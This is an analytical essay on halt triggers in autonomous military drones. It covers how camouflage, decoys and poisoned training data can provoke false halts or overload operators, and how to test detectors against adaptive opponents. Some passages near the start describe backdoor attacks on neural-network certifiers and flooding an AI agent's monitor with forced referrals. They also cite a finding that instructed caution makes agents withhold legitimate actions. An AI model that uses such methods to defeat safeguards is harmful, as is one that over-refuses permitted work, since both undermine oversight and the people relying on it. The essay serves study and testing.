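Suppose a drone searches a supply road on its own and takes ten images of each vehicle it approaches. It halts if the detector flags at least three. The detector flags 5% of images of plain trucks and 60% of images of striped ones, and the recognition model still labels both kinds correctly. If the images are independent, the drone halts on about 1% of plain trucks and on

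$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{10-k}\approx 99\%$$

of striped ones. Successive frames resemble one another, so the real figure would be lower. But even if all ten images of a truck always got the same result, the drone would halt on 60% of striped trucks, and every one of those halts would be false.

Paint helps less against a drone like the Hornet, whose operator picks the target on a screen. The operator has already seen the stripes, so flagging them during the approach adds no new information. The software could instead compare each image with the one the operator approved and halt only if the object no longer looks like the same vehicle.

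The same weakness affects other safeguards that stop a system when it is unsure. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies certifiers, programs meant to prove that no small change to an image could have altered the model's answer. If the proof fails, the system withholds the answer and turns to a fallback, such as a human. Unlike painting a truck, the attack in this paper requires access to the training data. After 1% of doctored examples were added to that data, a small mark on an image could cut the share of provable answers by up to 95 percentage points.

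*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested this kind of attack on a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor refers a decision to a human planner when a prediction conflicts with how machines wear out. It flagged 2.7% of undisturbed sensor readings. When the researchers altered the readings to provoke referrals, 96.1% of decisions went to humans. The agent ordered nothing wrong, but the average cost per decision rose from $6.90 to $43 under the researchers' cost model.

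More caution can make false halts easier to provoke. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a study of AI agents that receive false warnings, suggests that instructing an agent to be cautious may make it more likely to withhold legitimate actions. If a weapon's threshold $\tau$ is raised, an opponent can stop it with paint that looks less unusual.

### What the drone does after a flag

| Response to a flag | What the enemy gains | Effect of jamming the radio link |
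|---|---|---|
| Abort | The truck survives, and the attacker may lose the drone | None |
| Ask a human | Delay, and some of the operators' time | The drone cannot ask and follows a preset default |
| Continue under a stricter rule | The drone attacks fewer trucks | None, if the rule runs on the drone |

An aborted attack is the best outcome for the enemy, because a drone that cannot return or find another target is lost. A Hornet drone reportedly costs $6,000 (RFE/RL).

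While the link works, the attacker loses little by having the drone ask a human, because people easily recognize a target despite its stripes. Once the enemy jams the link, the drone can no longer ask, and if it aborts by default, it will abandon the attack.

A stricter rule might let the drone continue only if a thermal imager also shows a truck with a warm engine. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz give a simple formula for the overall performance of a system with a fallback,

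$$u_{\text{total}}=(1-a)\,u_{\text{model}}+a\,u_{\text{fallback}},$$

where $a$ is the share of cases that go to the fallback. Suppose the drone correctly attacks 90% of military trucks under its normal rule and 50% under the stricter one. If paint raises the share of halts from 5% to 60%, the overall figure falls from 88% to 66%. With a drone that aborts after every flag, it falls from 86% to 36%. The enemy can also prepare for the stricter rule, for instance by adding a thermal cover to the paint.

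The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a system to complete an attack within limits that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Scharre (2023) notes that an earlier version limited only the time an attack could take, while this one adds geographic limits and leaves room for others. Commanders could add a requirement that the target look familiar to the system, and a drone would then have to abort or ask an operator whenever a target did not. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

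### How flags overload the operators

Asking a human works only if someone is free to answer. Suppose a group of drones approaches 60 trucks an hour and halts on 5% of plain trucks and 90% of striped ones. Two operators review the flags, and each review takes four minutes on average, so together they can handle 30 an hour. If flags arrive at random and the length of reviews varies widely (an exponential distribution), the average wait before a review starts is

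$$W=\frac{s\,\rho^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $s$ is the average review time and $\rho$ is the share of their time that the operators are busy.

| Trucks with stripes | Flags per hour | Operators busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10% | 2 seconds |
| Half | 28.5 | 95% | 37 minutes |
| All | 54 | 100% | keeps growing |

With half the trucks striped, about 18 flags are waiting for review on average. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 37 kilometres during the average wait. Most drones would abort before then, which would shorten the queue but leave their requests unreviewed. With all the trucks striped, the backlog grows by 24 flags every hour.

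An army with enough operators can fix this. Six would cut the average wait to about 20 seconds even if every truck were striped. Two would keep it to about 15 seconds if they needed only one minute per flag. Operators can recognise stripes in a moment, but they may need longer to check that the truck under them is military.

Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar queue without any enemy. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog that added to congestion. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called it an "operational management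 failure" and did not think the cars' software was at fault. Staff who can handle independent requests can be overwhelmed when a single cause, such as a new paint scheme, produces thousands of them.

But Arunkumar and colleagues point out that an attacker who forces referrals gives up secrecy, because an abnormal rate of referrals is evidence of an attack. They have not yet tested an alarm based on this. In the example, at the normal rate of three flags an hour, chance alone would produce ten or more in about one hour out of 900. Fog could also cause a spike like that, so someone still has to look at the pictures to find the cause.

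### How people respond to many false alarms

Even with enough operators, frequent false halts may make them look less carefully. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds to miss as few dangerous events as possible, so most alarms are false. People may then respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. A review of hospital monitors, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and others turned alarms off.

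Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

The closest experiment to a military operator's task also found no simple cry-wolf effect. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people recruited at a Canadian university to find mines in sonar images with the help of recognition software. The software raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images in one round and 24% in another. It missed fewer mines at the higher rate, so its overall accuracy stayed the same. Participants who were not told about the change became *more* willing to report a mine at the higher rate. Those who knew the rate judged more consistently and trusted the software more. At the higher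 rate, participants were slightly worse at telling mines from empty seabed than without the software.

This suggests that an army should tell operators when new paint has raised the rate of false halts. However, the participants worked for course credit and a ten-dollar bonus. The false alarm rate also only doubled in the study, while flags in the queue example rise more than ninefold when half the trucks have stripes.

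The effect of an operator's inattention depends on what the drone does when nobody answers. If it needs approval to continue, an ignored request saves the target, but if it only issues a warning and flies on, it may hit the wrong vehicle. A hurried operator who approves every request creates the same danger, so an enemy who provokes enough false halts may also cause wrong strikes.

### Treating strange paint as a sign of the enemy

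Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". An army could likewise train its drones to look for striped trucks, as Newdick suggests. This would restore attacks on them and clear the operators' queue, but the stripes would then be a reason to strike.

The danger depends on how many enemy vehicles still carry the pattern. Suppose 200 military and 800 civilian vehicles use a road. Half the military vehicles have stripes, and the model also mistakenly detects stripes on 1% of the civilian ones, perhaps because of a logo or a patterned tarpaulin. Under a rule to attack every vehicle detected as striped, a drone attacks 100 military vehicles and 8 civilian ones, so 7% of its targets are civilian. If the enemy repaints all but ten of its striped vehicles, the civilian share rises to 44%. If the enemy stops using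 stripes altogether, every target is civilian. The drones' owner therefore has to withdraw the rule as soon as the enemy stops using the paint, but may notice the change late.

A more general rule that treated any unfamiliar vehicle as hostile would be far worse. Unfamiliarity would then make a vehicle a target instead of triggering a halt, even if it was an ambulance in new colours or an unusual farm machine. De Cubber told RFE/RL that the list of targets should be tightly constrained.

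The enemy may also learn the rule. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted, readable object-recognition software in the wreckage of the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. An army that found a rule about stripes in a captured drone could stop painting its own trucks and paint decoys or civilian vehicles instead. In a letter about American policy, US Senator Gallego (2026) raised the related concern that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident, because the United States could then lose access to foreign bases.

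A safer way to use the pattern is to move striped vehicles to the front of the operators' queue. An operator would still have to confirm that the vehicle is military, but would see it sooner.

### When a halted attack can be resumed

A halt trigger may still be useful in war even if an opponent can stop a drone with a tin of paint, because an army can resume a halted attack but cannot undo a strike on a bus. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the army is to get a second opportunity to attack.

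Let $q$ be the probability that a flagged vehicle is civilian, $H$ the harm of striking it, $V$ the value of destroying a military target, and $r$ the chance of another opportunity after a halt. If the human review is always right, halting is the better choice when

$$q\,H>(1-q)(1-r)\,V.$$

The left side is the expected harm of continuing, and the right side is the expected loss from letting a real target escape. Suppose $H$ is ten times $V$. Before the paint spreads, 40% of flagged vehicles are civilian, and halting is better even if there is no second opportunity. Once most flags come from striped military trucks, the civilian share $q$ may fall to 5%, and halting is better only if $r$ exceeds 47%. If $H$ is twenty times $V$, halting is always better. The law of war also limits how far a commander may trade civilian lives against trucks, so the commander cannot choose $H$ freely.

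A second chance to attack is likely if the truck is parked, the link works and another drone is nearby. It is unlikely if the target is a rocket launcher that leaves within minutes of firing, or if the weapon is a missile that cannot circle. The Department of Defense recognises that excessive caution has drawbacks, and states in its directive that minimising failures does not mean seeking "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

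Halting a defensive system can get people killed. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds, too soon for even a one-minute review. The directive exempts some supervised systems from its special senior review, including those that protect crewed ships and occupied bases from sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only equipment as targets. An operator must still be able to stop them. Halting during a wave of Shaheds and decoys may let a warhead through. A wrong shot usually wastes only an interceptor, although it could kill hundreds of people if airliners use the same airspace.

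*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) contrasts the classical practice of stopping a system outside its tested conditions with the need to keep some systems, such as crewed aircraft, operating. If a ship's defensive system is flagged as outside its tested conditions, it could keep operating under a stricter rule, firing only at objects that fly fast and directly towards the ship. Strange paint or an odd radar echo would then give an attacking missile little protection, because the missile still has to fly at the ship.

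## Testing a detector against an opponent who adapts

The conditions a weapon has been tested in include the countermeasures used against it during testing. If testers tried only fog and unfamiliar types of vehicle, an enemy can take the weapon outside those conditions with a little paint. US policy requires tests against an enemy who reacts, but doesn't specify how to run them.

### What the rules require

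US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures, and it required tests and training to "ensure" that the weapon would work. Scharre calls the new wording a softer requirement. Testers can also meet it, since no test can ensure that a weapon will work against a countermeasure the enemy has yet to invent.

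"Realistic and practicable" countermeasures correspond roughly to the set $\mathcal{A}$ in the earlier formula, the cases an opponent can build, afford and has a use for. "Adaptive" implies that the opposing side in a test should be able to respond to the results. But the directive doesn't set a number of rounds, a budget for the opposing side or a maximum rate of missed alarms. It leaves such standards to the Pentagon's engineering and testing offices.

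For weapons that use AI, the directive also requires resistance to "adversarial attacks and spoofing", in line with a separate plan for responsible AI. In April 2026, 29 of that plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

Several provisions deal with change over time. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Its owners must then watch for changes on the battlefield that call for more tests. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if the expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the first review. An unmodified drone that encounters a new kind of paint might therefore get more tests but no new review.

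The directive requires a legal review of modifications too. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) discusses how to organise such reviews when battlefield technology changes quickly. If every retrained model counts as a modification, its legal review adds to the retraining lag.

These requirements come from the 2023 text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the presidential order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it and required a review every year after that. An updated version may change the wording.

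NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets a more general rule. Its reliability principle requires testing of an application's safety, security and robustness within well-defined uses, throughout its life. The American directive contains almost the same principle but adds more specific demands. The NATO principle does not mention an opponent, so a developer could arguably satisfy it by testing only on natural shift, unless the defined use includes an enemy who interferes.

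### A test in rounds

Engineers could begin a test against an adaptive opponent by freezing the recognition model, the detector, the threshold $\tau$ and the halting rule. If they moved the threshold between rounds, nobody could tell whether a change in the results came from the enemy's new covers or from the new threshold.

A separate team then plays the enemy. It gets real vehicles, materials and a budget, and builds perhaps ten designs per round, including decoys and covers for real trucks. A drone without a warhead flies 20 approaches to each design, from different sides and at different hours, while its software records every label, familiarity score and halt. The organisers also place plain military trucks and civilian vehicles on the range, so a detector cannot do well by flagging everything.

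After each round, the organisers give the team whatever feedback the rules allow. The team scraps its failures, revises the designs that came closest to working and builds the next ten. Five rounds take 1,000 approaches of six minutes each, or 100 hours of flying, plus the flights over ordinary vehicles.

For each round, the organisers report the average over all designs and the result for the worst one. They count missed alarms and false halts separately. In this invented example, the team is trying to get decoys accepted:

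| Round | Decoy approaches that caused a halt, average | Same, for the worst design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 45% |
| 3 | 71% | 25% |
| 4 | 70% | 20% |
| 5 | 70% | 20% |

The first-round average is the figure closest to an ordinary benchmark score. If an army mass-produced the best decoy, the detector would score roughly the 20% in the last row. The figures level off after round 4, which could mean that no better decoy exists or that the team ran out of ideas.

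The worst result needs a second measurement, because picking the lowest of ten noisy figures exaggerates how bad it is. Suppose all ten designs really cause a halt in 90% of approaches. With 20 independent approaches to each design, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 79% by chance. The organisers should therefore fly a new set of approaches to the design with the lowest rate and report only the results from that set.

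After the last round, the engineers receive the winning designs and retrain the model. The organisers time the retraining to measure the lag on a real countermeasure and to provide evidence on whether the system meets the directive's requirement for fast reprogramming. The opposing team then gets one more round against the retrained model, a step that RAND's test with corner reflectors left out.

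Recordings from such a test are useful for training, but less useful as a fixed benchmark for comparing later detectors. The team designed its decoys to beat the old detector, so a new one may do well on the recordings merely because it fails on different decoys.

### What access and budget stand for

The organisers have to decide how strong an enemy to simulate, and a real enemy may or may not have the capabilities they choose.

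| What the team gets | Modest version and the enemy it represents | Generous version and the enemy it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | None: a unit meeting the drone for the first time | Which vehicles the drone attacked: a unit that counts its losses |
| Software | None: an army that has recovered no intact drone | The model and detector: an army that has copied them from a wreck |
| Materials | Nets, paint and scrap: a battery that builds its own decoys | Inflatables and thermal covers made to order: an army with industrial suppliers |
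| Time between rounds | A day: crews who repaint their own trucks | Six weeks: a factory that changes its product |

Feedback can also be unreliable. Organisers can imitate the earlier observer, who misread one attack in five, by giving the team false results at the same rate.

The opponent's budget should depend on what the camouflage or decoy protects. An army will spend far more to hide a radar than a supply truck, so using the same limit for both would make the radar test too easy for the detector or the truck test too hard.

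If the budget allows only two versions of the test, one could use all the modest settings and the other all the generous ones. A detector that fails the modest test is unfit for use against almost any enemy. One that passes it but fails the generous test may still be useful, as long as the enemy does not get the software.

### Leaving out a whole family of countermeasures

Armies that cannot run such trials can get part of the information from pictures they already have, if they hold back every picture of certain camouflage nets for testing. If they set aside a random fifth of the pictures instead, photographs of the same net would end up in both the training and the test set, and the test would measure how well the system recognizes nets it was trained on.

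A better method is to sort the countermeasures into families, such as nets, stripes, tyres, thermal covers and inflatables. Engineers develop the system with four of the families, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each family has been held out once. In an invented example, a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar test pictures when the pictures are split at random. When whole families are held out, it flags 90% of stripes, 85% of tyres, 60% of thermal covers, 50% of nets and 20% of inflatables. The average is 61% and the worst result is 20%. In practice, inflatables would probably be among the hardest because they imitate the target.

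Holding out a family of countermeasures matters even for detectors that need no unfamiliar examples for training. Engineers still choose detectors and set thresholds based on performance, and if they pick a detector because it flags camouflage nets well, they have used information about nets. They must therefore keep the held-out family out of those decisions too.

Sorting countermeasures into families is partly a matter of judgement. A striped thermal cover belongs to two families, and if either remains in the training data, the test is easier than it looks. The five families also cover only countermeasures that somebody has already thought of. Leaving tyres out of the training data imitates the surprise of 2023, but the next new countermeasure may not resemble any of these families.

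### Training on earlier months and testing on later ones

Engineers can also divide pictures by date. For example, they can train on everything up to the end of March and test on April, May and June separately. The later months contain whatever the enemy actually did next, including small changes that no one would have thought of as a family.

Researchers have used this method for years on malware, where the opponents are also people. A classifier tries to tell malicious phone apps from harmless ones, and the authors of malicious apps rewrite them to get past it. The usual score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are right, with recall $R$, the share of malicious apps caught:

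$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) asked why published classifiers scored as high as 0.99 if malicious Android apps were still a problem. One reason was that many studies trained classifiers on apps newer than some of those in the test set. A random split puts some of a new malware family in the training data, so the classifier has already been trained on that family when it is tested.

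A malware study tested three classifiers on about 129,000 apps from three years, under three rules. Every training app had to be older than every test app. Malicious and harmless apps had to come from the same periods, because a classifier given old malware and new harmless apps can learn to tell old from new. The test data also had to contain a realistic proportion of malicious apps. The second rule also applies to vehicles. If all the plain trucks were photographed in January and all the striped ones in June, a detector may learn to tell them apart by the snow.

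To summarise a run of $N$ monthly scores $f(1),\dots,f(N)$, Pendlebury and colleagues used the area under the curve of score against time:

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k)+f(k+1)}{2}.$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months give 0.7 on this measure. The three classifiers' F1 scores, measured this way over two years of later apps, ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.65.

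A detector's performance can decline quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner trained a classifier on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months of new ones. They then had the system choose new apps for analysts to label and retrained it on those labels. With this method, the system missed 9% of malicious apps, compared with 14% for the best earlier method of that kind, and its performance was steadier over seven years of data.

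The finding that a random split can hide most of the decline also applies to trucks, but these numbers do not, because a malware author can change an app much faster than an army can change a cover.

A test split by date also mixes shift caused by an adversary with natural shift, because harmless apps and the seasons at the front change too. Undisguised trucks can serve as a control. Suppose a recognition model labels 90% of undisguised trucks correctly in March and 84% in June, while its accuracy on all trucks falls from 88% to 62%. The 6-point drop on undisguised trucks suggests how much the season and the cameras contributed. The other 20 points of the 26-point drop on all trucks probably come from new covers and paint, provided that the disguised and undisguised trucks used similar roads.

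Neither way of holding data back tests the detector against an opponent who reacts to it. The enemy adopted the June covers in response to whatever drones were flying in spring. A new detector may face different covers once it is in service, so trials with an opposing team are still necessary.

### The military pictures that exist

Malware researchers have plenty of data for tests based on dated samples. The LAMDA benchmark (2025) contains more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. No comparable public dataset exists for military vehicles. The standard radar collection, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s, and researchers usually train on images taken at an angle of 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on images taken at 15 degrees, which is a very small natural shift.

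STORE, a newer European collection, comes from a European Defence Fund project and is open only to the project's partners. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used 3,316 frames from 80 of its videos, filmed at a military site in France and near Kongsberg in Norway. The vehicles include T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles and self-propelled howitzers, as well as civilian cars and vans. Some footage shows snow or rain, and trees partly hide some of the vehicles.

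Liezenga and colleagues compared eight families of object-detection models trained mainly on civilian photographs. The best, RT-DETR, had an average precision close to 30% in both aerial and ground-level images. Further training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities improved the models' results from the air but worsened them from the ground. All the models had trouble with small objects seen from above, which is how a truck first appears to a drone. The researchers conclude that models for military use still need military training data.

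The comparison tests natural shift, from civilian scenes to military ones. Because the data are not public, the models cannot have seen the pictures in training. But the researchers merged all vehicles into one class so that they could include civilian models, and a model that labelled both a tank and a family car "vehicle" was right both times. The scores therefore don't measure whether a model can tell a military truck from a bus.

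The collection is poorly suited to testing a detector against an enemy, because its description mentions no decoys, camouflage nets, thermal covers or unusual paint. It also comes from only two recording campaigns, so there is no series of months to split by date. Splitting it by place would also change the viewpoint, because all the frames from France were filmed from the air and all those from Norway from the ground.

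TNO's photographs of real camouflage fill a small part of the gap, though most are close-ups from the ground. Ukraine's monthly video streams would suit dated tests far better if someone recorded when each new cover first appeared. An army could also record its own decoys and covers during exercises, filming the same vehicle with and without its cover from the same flight path. Comparing the two recordings would show how much of a change in the score comes from the cover.

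### What sixty clean trials are worth

Suppose a detector sets off the halt trigger in every one of $n$ independent trials with unfamiliar vehicles. Its true miss rate $p$ need not be zero, because the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Sixty trials without a miss support a claim that the detector's miss rate is at most 5%. Supporting a claim of 1% takes 300 such trials, and 0.1% takes 3,000. One miss in sixty trials raises the bound to 7.7%.

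The meaning of the 5% depends on how the testers chose the trials. If they flew sixty approaches to one netted truck, it is the miss rate for that net. If they flew one approach to each of sixty randomly chosen designs, it is the average miss rate across designs. One design in twenty may still evade the detector every time, and an opponent could search for it.

The trials also have to be independent. If a detector made no mistakes on STORE's 3,316 frames, treating every frame as a trial would give a 95% upper bound of 0.09% on its error rate. Counting each of the 80 videos as one trial is fairer and gives 3.7%. If the detector's success depends mainly on the landscape, there are only two trials, one in France and one in Norway, and the bound is 78%.

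### When a result should expire

The bound applies to vehicles drawn in the same way as those in the trials. When the enemy adopts a new method, some of the vehicles come from a different source, for which the number of trials is zero. If a share $c$ of unfamiliar vehicles now uses the new method, all one can guarantee after sixty clean trials is

$$\text{miss rate}\le(1-c)\times5\%+c\times100\%.$$

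At $c=10\%$, the bound rises from 5% to 14.5%, and at $c=30\%$ it rises to 33.5%. The detector may do much better than these bounds, but the sixty trials no longer provide evidence that it does.

An army could therefore put an expiry date on each result. If new methods appear at random, on average once every $T$ days, the chance that none appears within $V$ days is $e^{-V/T}$. To be 80% sure that the enemy's methods are still the ones in the test, the result should expire after

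$$V=-T\ln 0.8\approx0.22\,T.$$

| Average time between new methods | Result expires after |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 9 days |
| 6 months | 40 days |
| 1 year | 81 days |

A full programme of opposed trials takes longer than nine days, so if test results expired at the pace of electronic warfare, the weapon would never be approved. Visual countermeasures seem to change more slowly, so test results that stay valid for two or three months might be workable.

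Some events should also trigger a new test before the scheduled date, such as troops reporting a new cover, the enemy capturing an intact drone, or any retraining of the model or detector. A sudden rise in flags should also trigger one, though a perfect decoy would not cause such a rise.

To find countermeasures that the detector misses, an army has to look at attacks that went ahead. Each week, analysts could review a random sample of 60 recordings from engagements the detector didn't flag. If they find none that should have been halted, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of that week's unflagged engagements that should have been. This share differs from the detector's miss rate because it also depends on how many unfamiliar vehicles the drones met, but it has the advantage of being measured against the current enemy. The analysts need evidence beyond the drone's own picture,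 such as a second drone's view of the wreckage, because a decoy that fooled the software may fool them too.

The consequence of expiry matters as much as the date. The drones could go back to requiring an operator's approval for every target until new test results arrive. Grounding them altogether would give units a strong reason to ignore the date.

### Cost, secrecy and imagination

There are too few people to supervise such tests. In June 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported large staff cuts at the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing and warned that effective oversight would be difficult. The office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes in a fast-track scheme for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Oliverio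 adds that the division in charge of the responsible-AI plan had filled three of its ten posts by February.

Repeated rounds of testing would also depart from current practice. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that an earlier GAO audit called the testers' role "reactive" and found that Pentagon policy did not fully reflect good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly.

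The materials for such tests are cheap. Alexander and Burlison, the two air defence officers who described Ukraine's wooden Patriots for the Modern War Institute, recommend giving American units broken equipment to build decoys with, and a test team could use the same scrap. The test drones survive because they break off before impact. Testing early may also save money. The Department of Defense's guidebook for testers, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), presents testing for things like unexpected behaviour as a way to avoid costly rework.

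Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the most useful product of a test, a list of designs that defeat the detector, is also what an enemy would most like to have. Publishing only the settings, the number of rounds and the average and worst results would reveal less. But an enemy who saw only a figure of 20% would still learn that searching for such designs is worthwhile, so an army may prefer to publish nothing and show the details to a security-cleared outside body. The public would then have to trust that body's judgement. Satellites can also see trials held in the open, although a hangar or a forest can hide the designs between flights.

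A test team may also be less inventive than an enemy whose life depends on the result. The worst result in the test is therefore only an upper limit on the detector's performance against an enemy who can build everything the team can. The natural average is also an upper limit, but the worst test result is usually much lower and more useful. Failing the test is strong evidence against a detector, but passing it is evidence of good performance only against enemies who are no more inventive than the team.

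American units may be short of practice with decoys. Alexander and Burlison write that US Patriot batteries have no decoy equipment of their own and need approval from division or corps commanders to use any, and that the army's manual of air defence techniques has one sentence on decoys. Ukrainian batteries adapt their decoys to local needs themselves. A test team that included people with that experience would imitate an enemy better than a team of software engineers.

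Using two teams that do not communicate gives a rough idea of how much both have overlooked. Suppose one team finds eight kinds of design that pass the detector, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. If every design is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

$$\frac{8\times6}{4}=12.$$

The teams have found ten different designs, so about two remain to be found. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate will be too low if both teams think of the same designs because they had the same training, or if some designs are much harder to find than others. A third team from another country's army would help check for the first problem but not the second, because a design that nobody on any team would think of does not affect the overlap between their lists.
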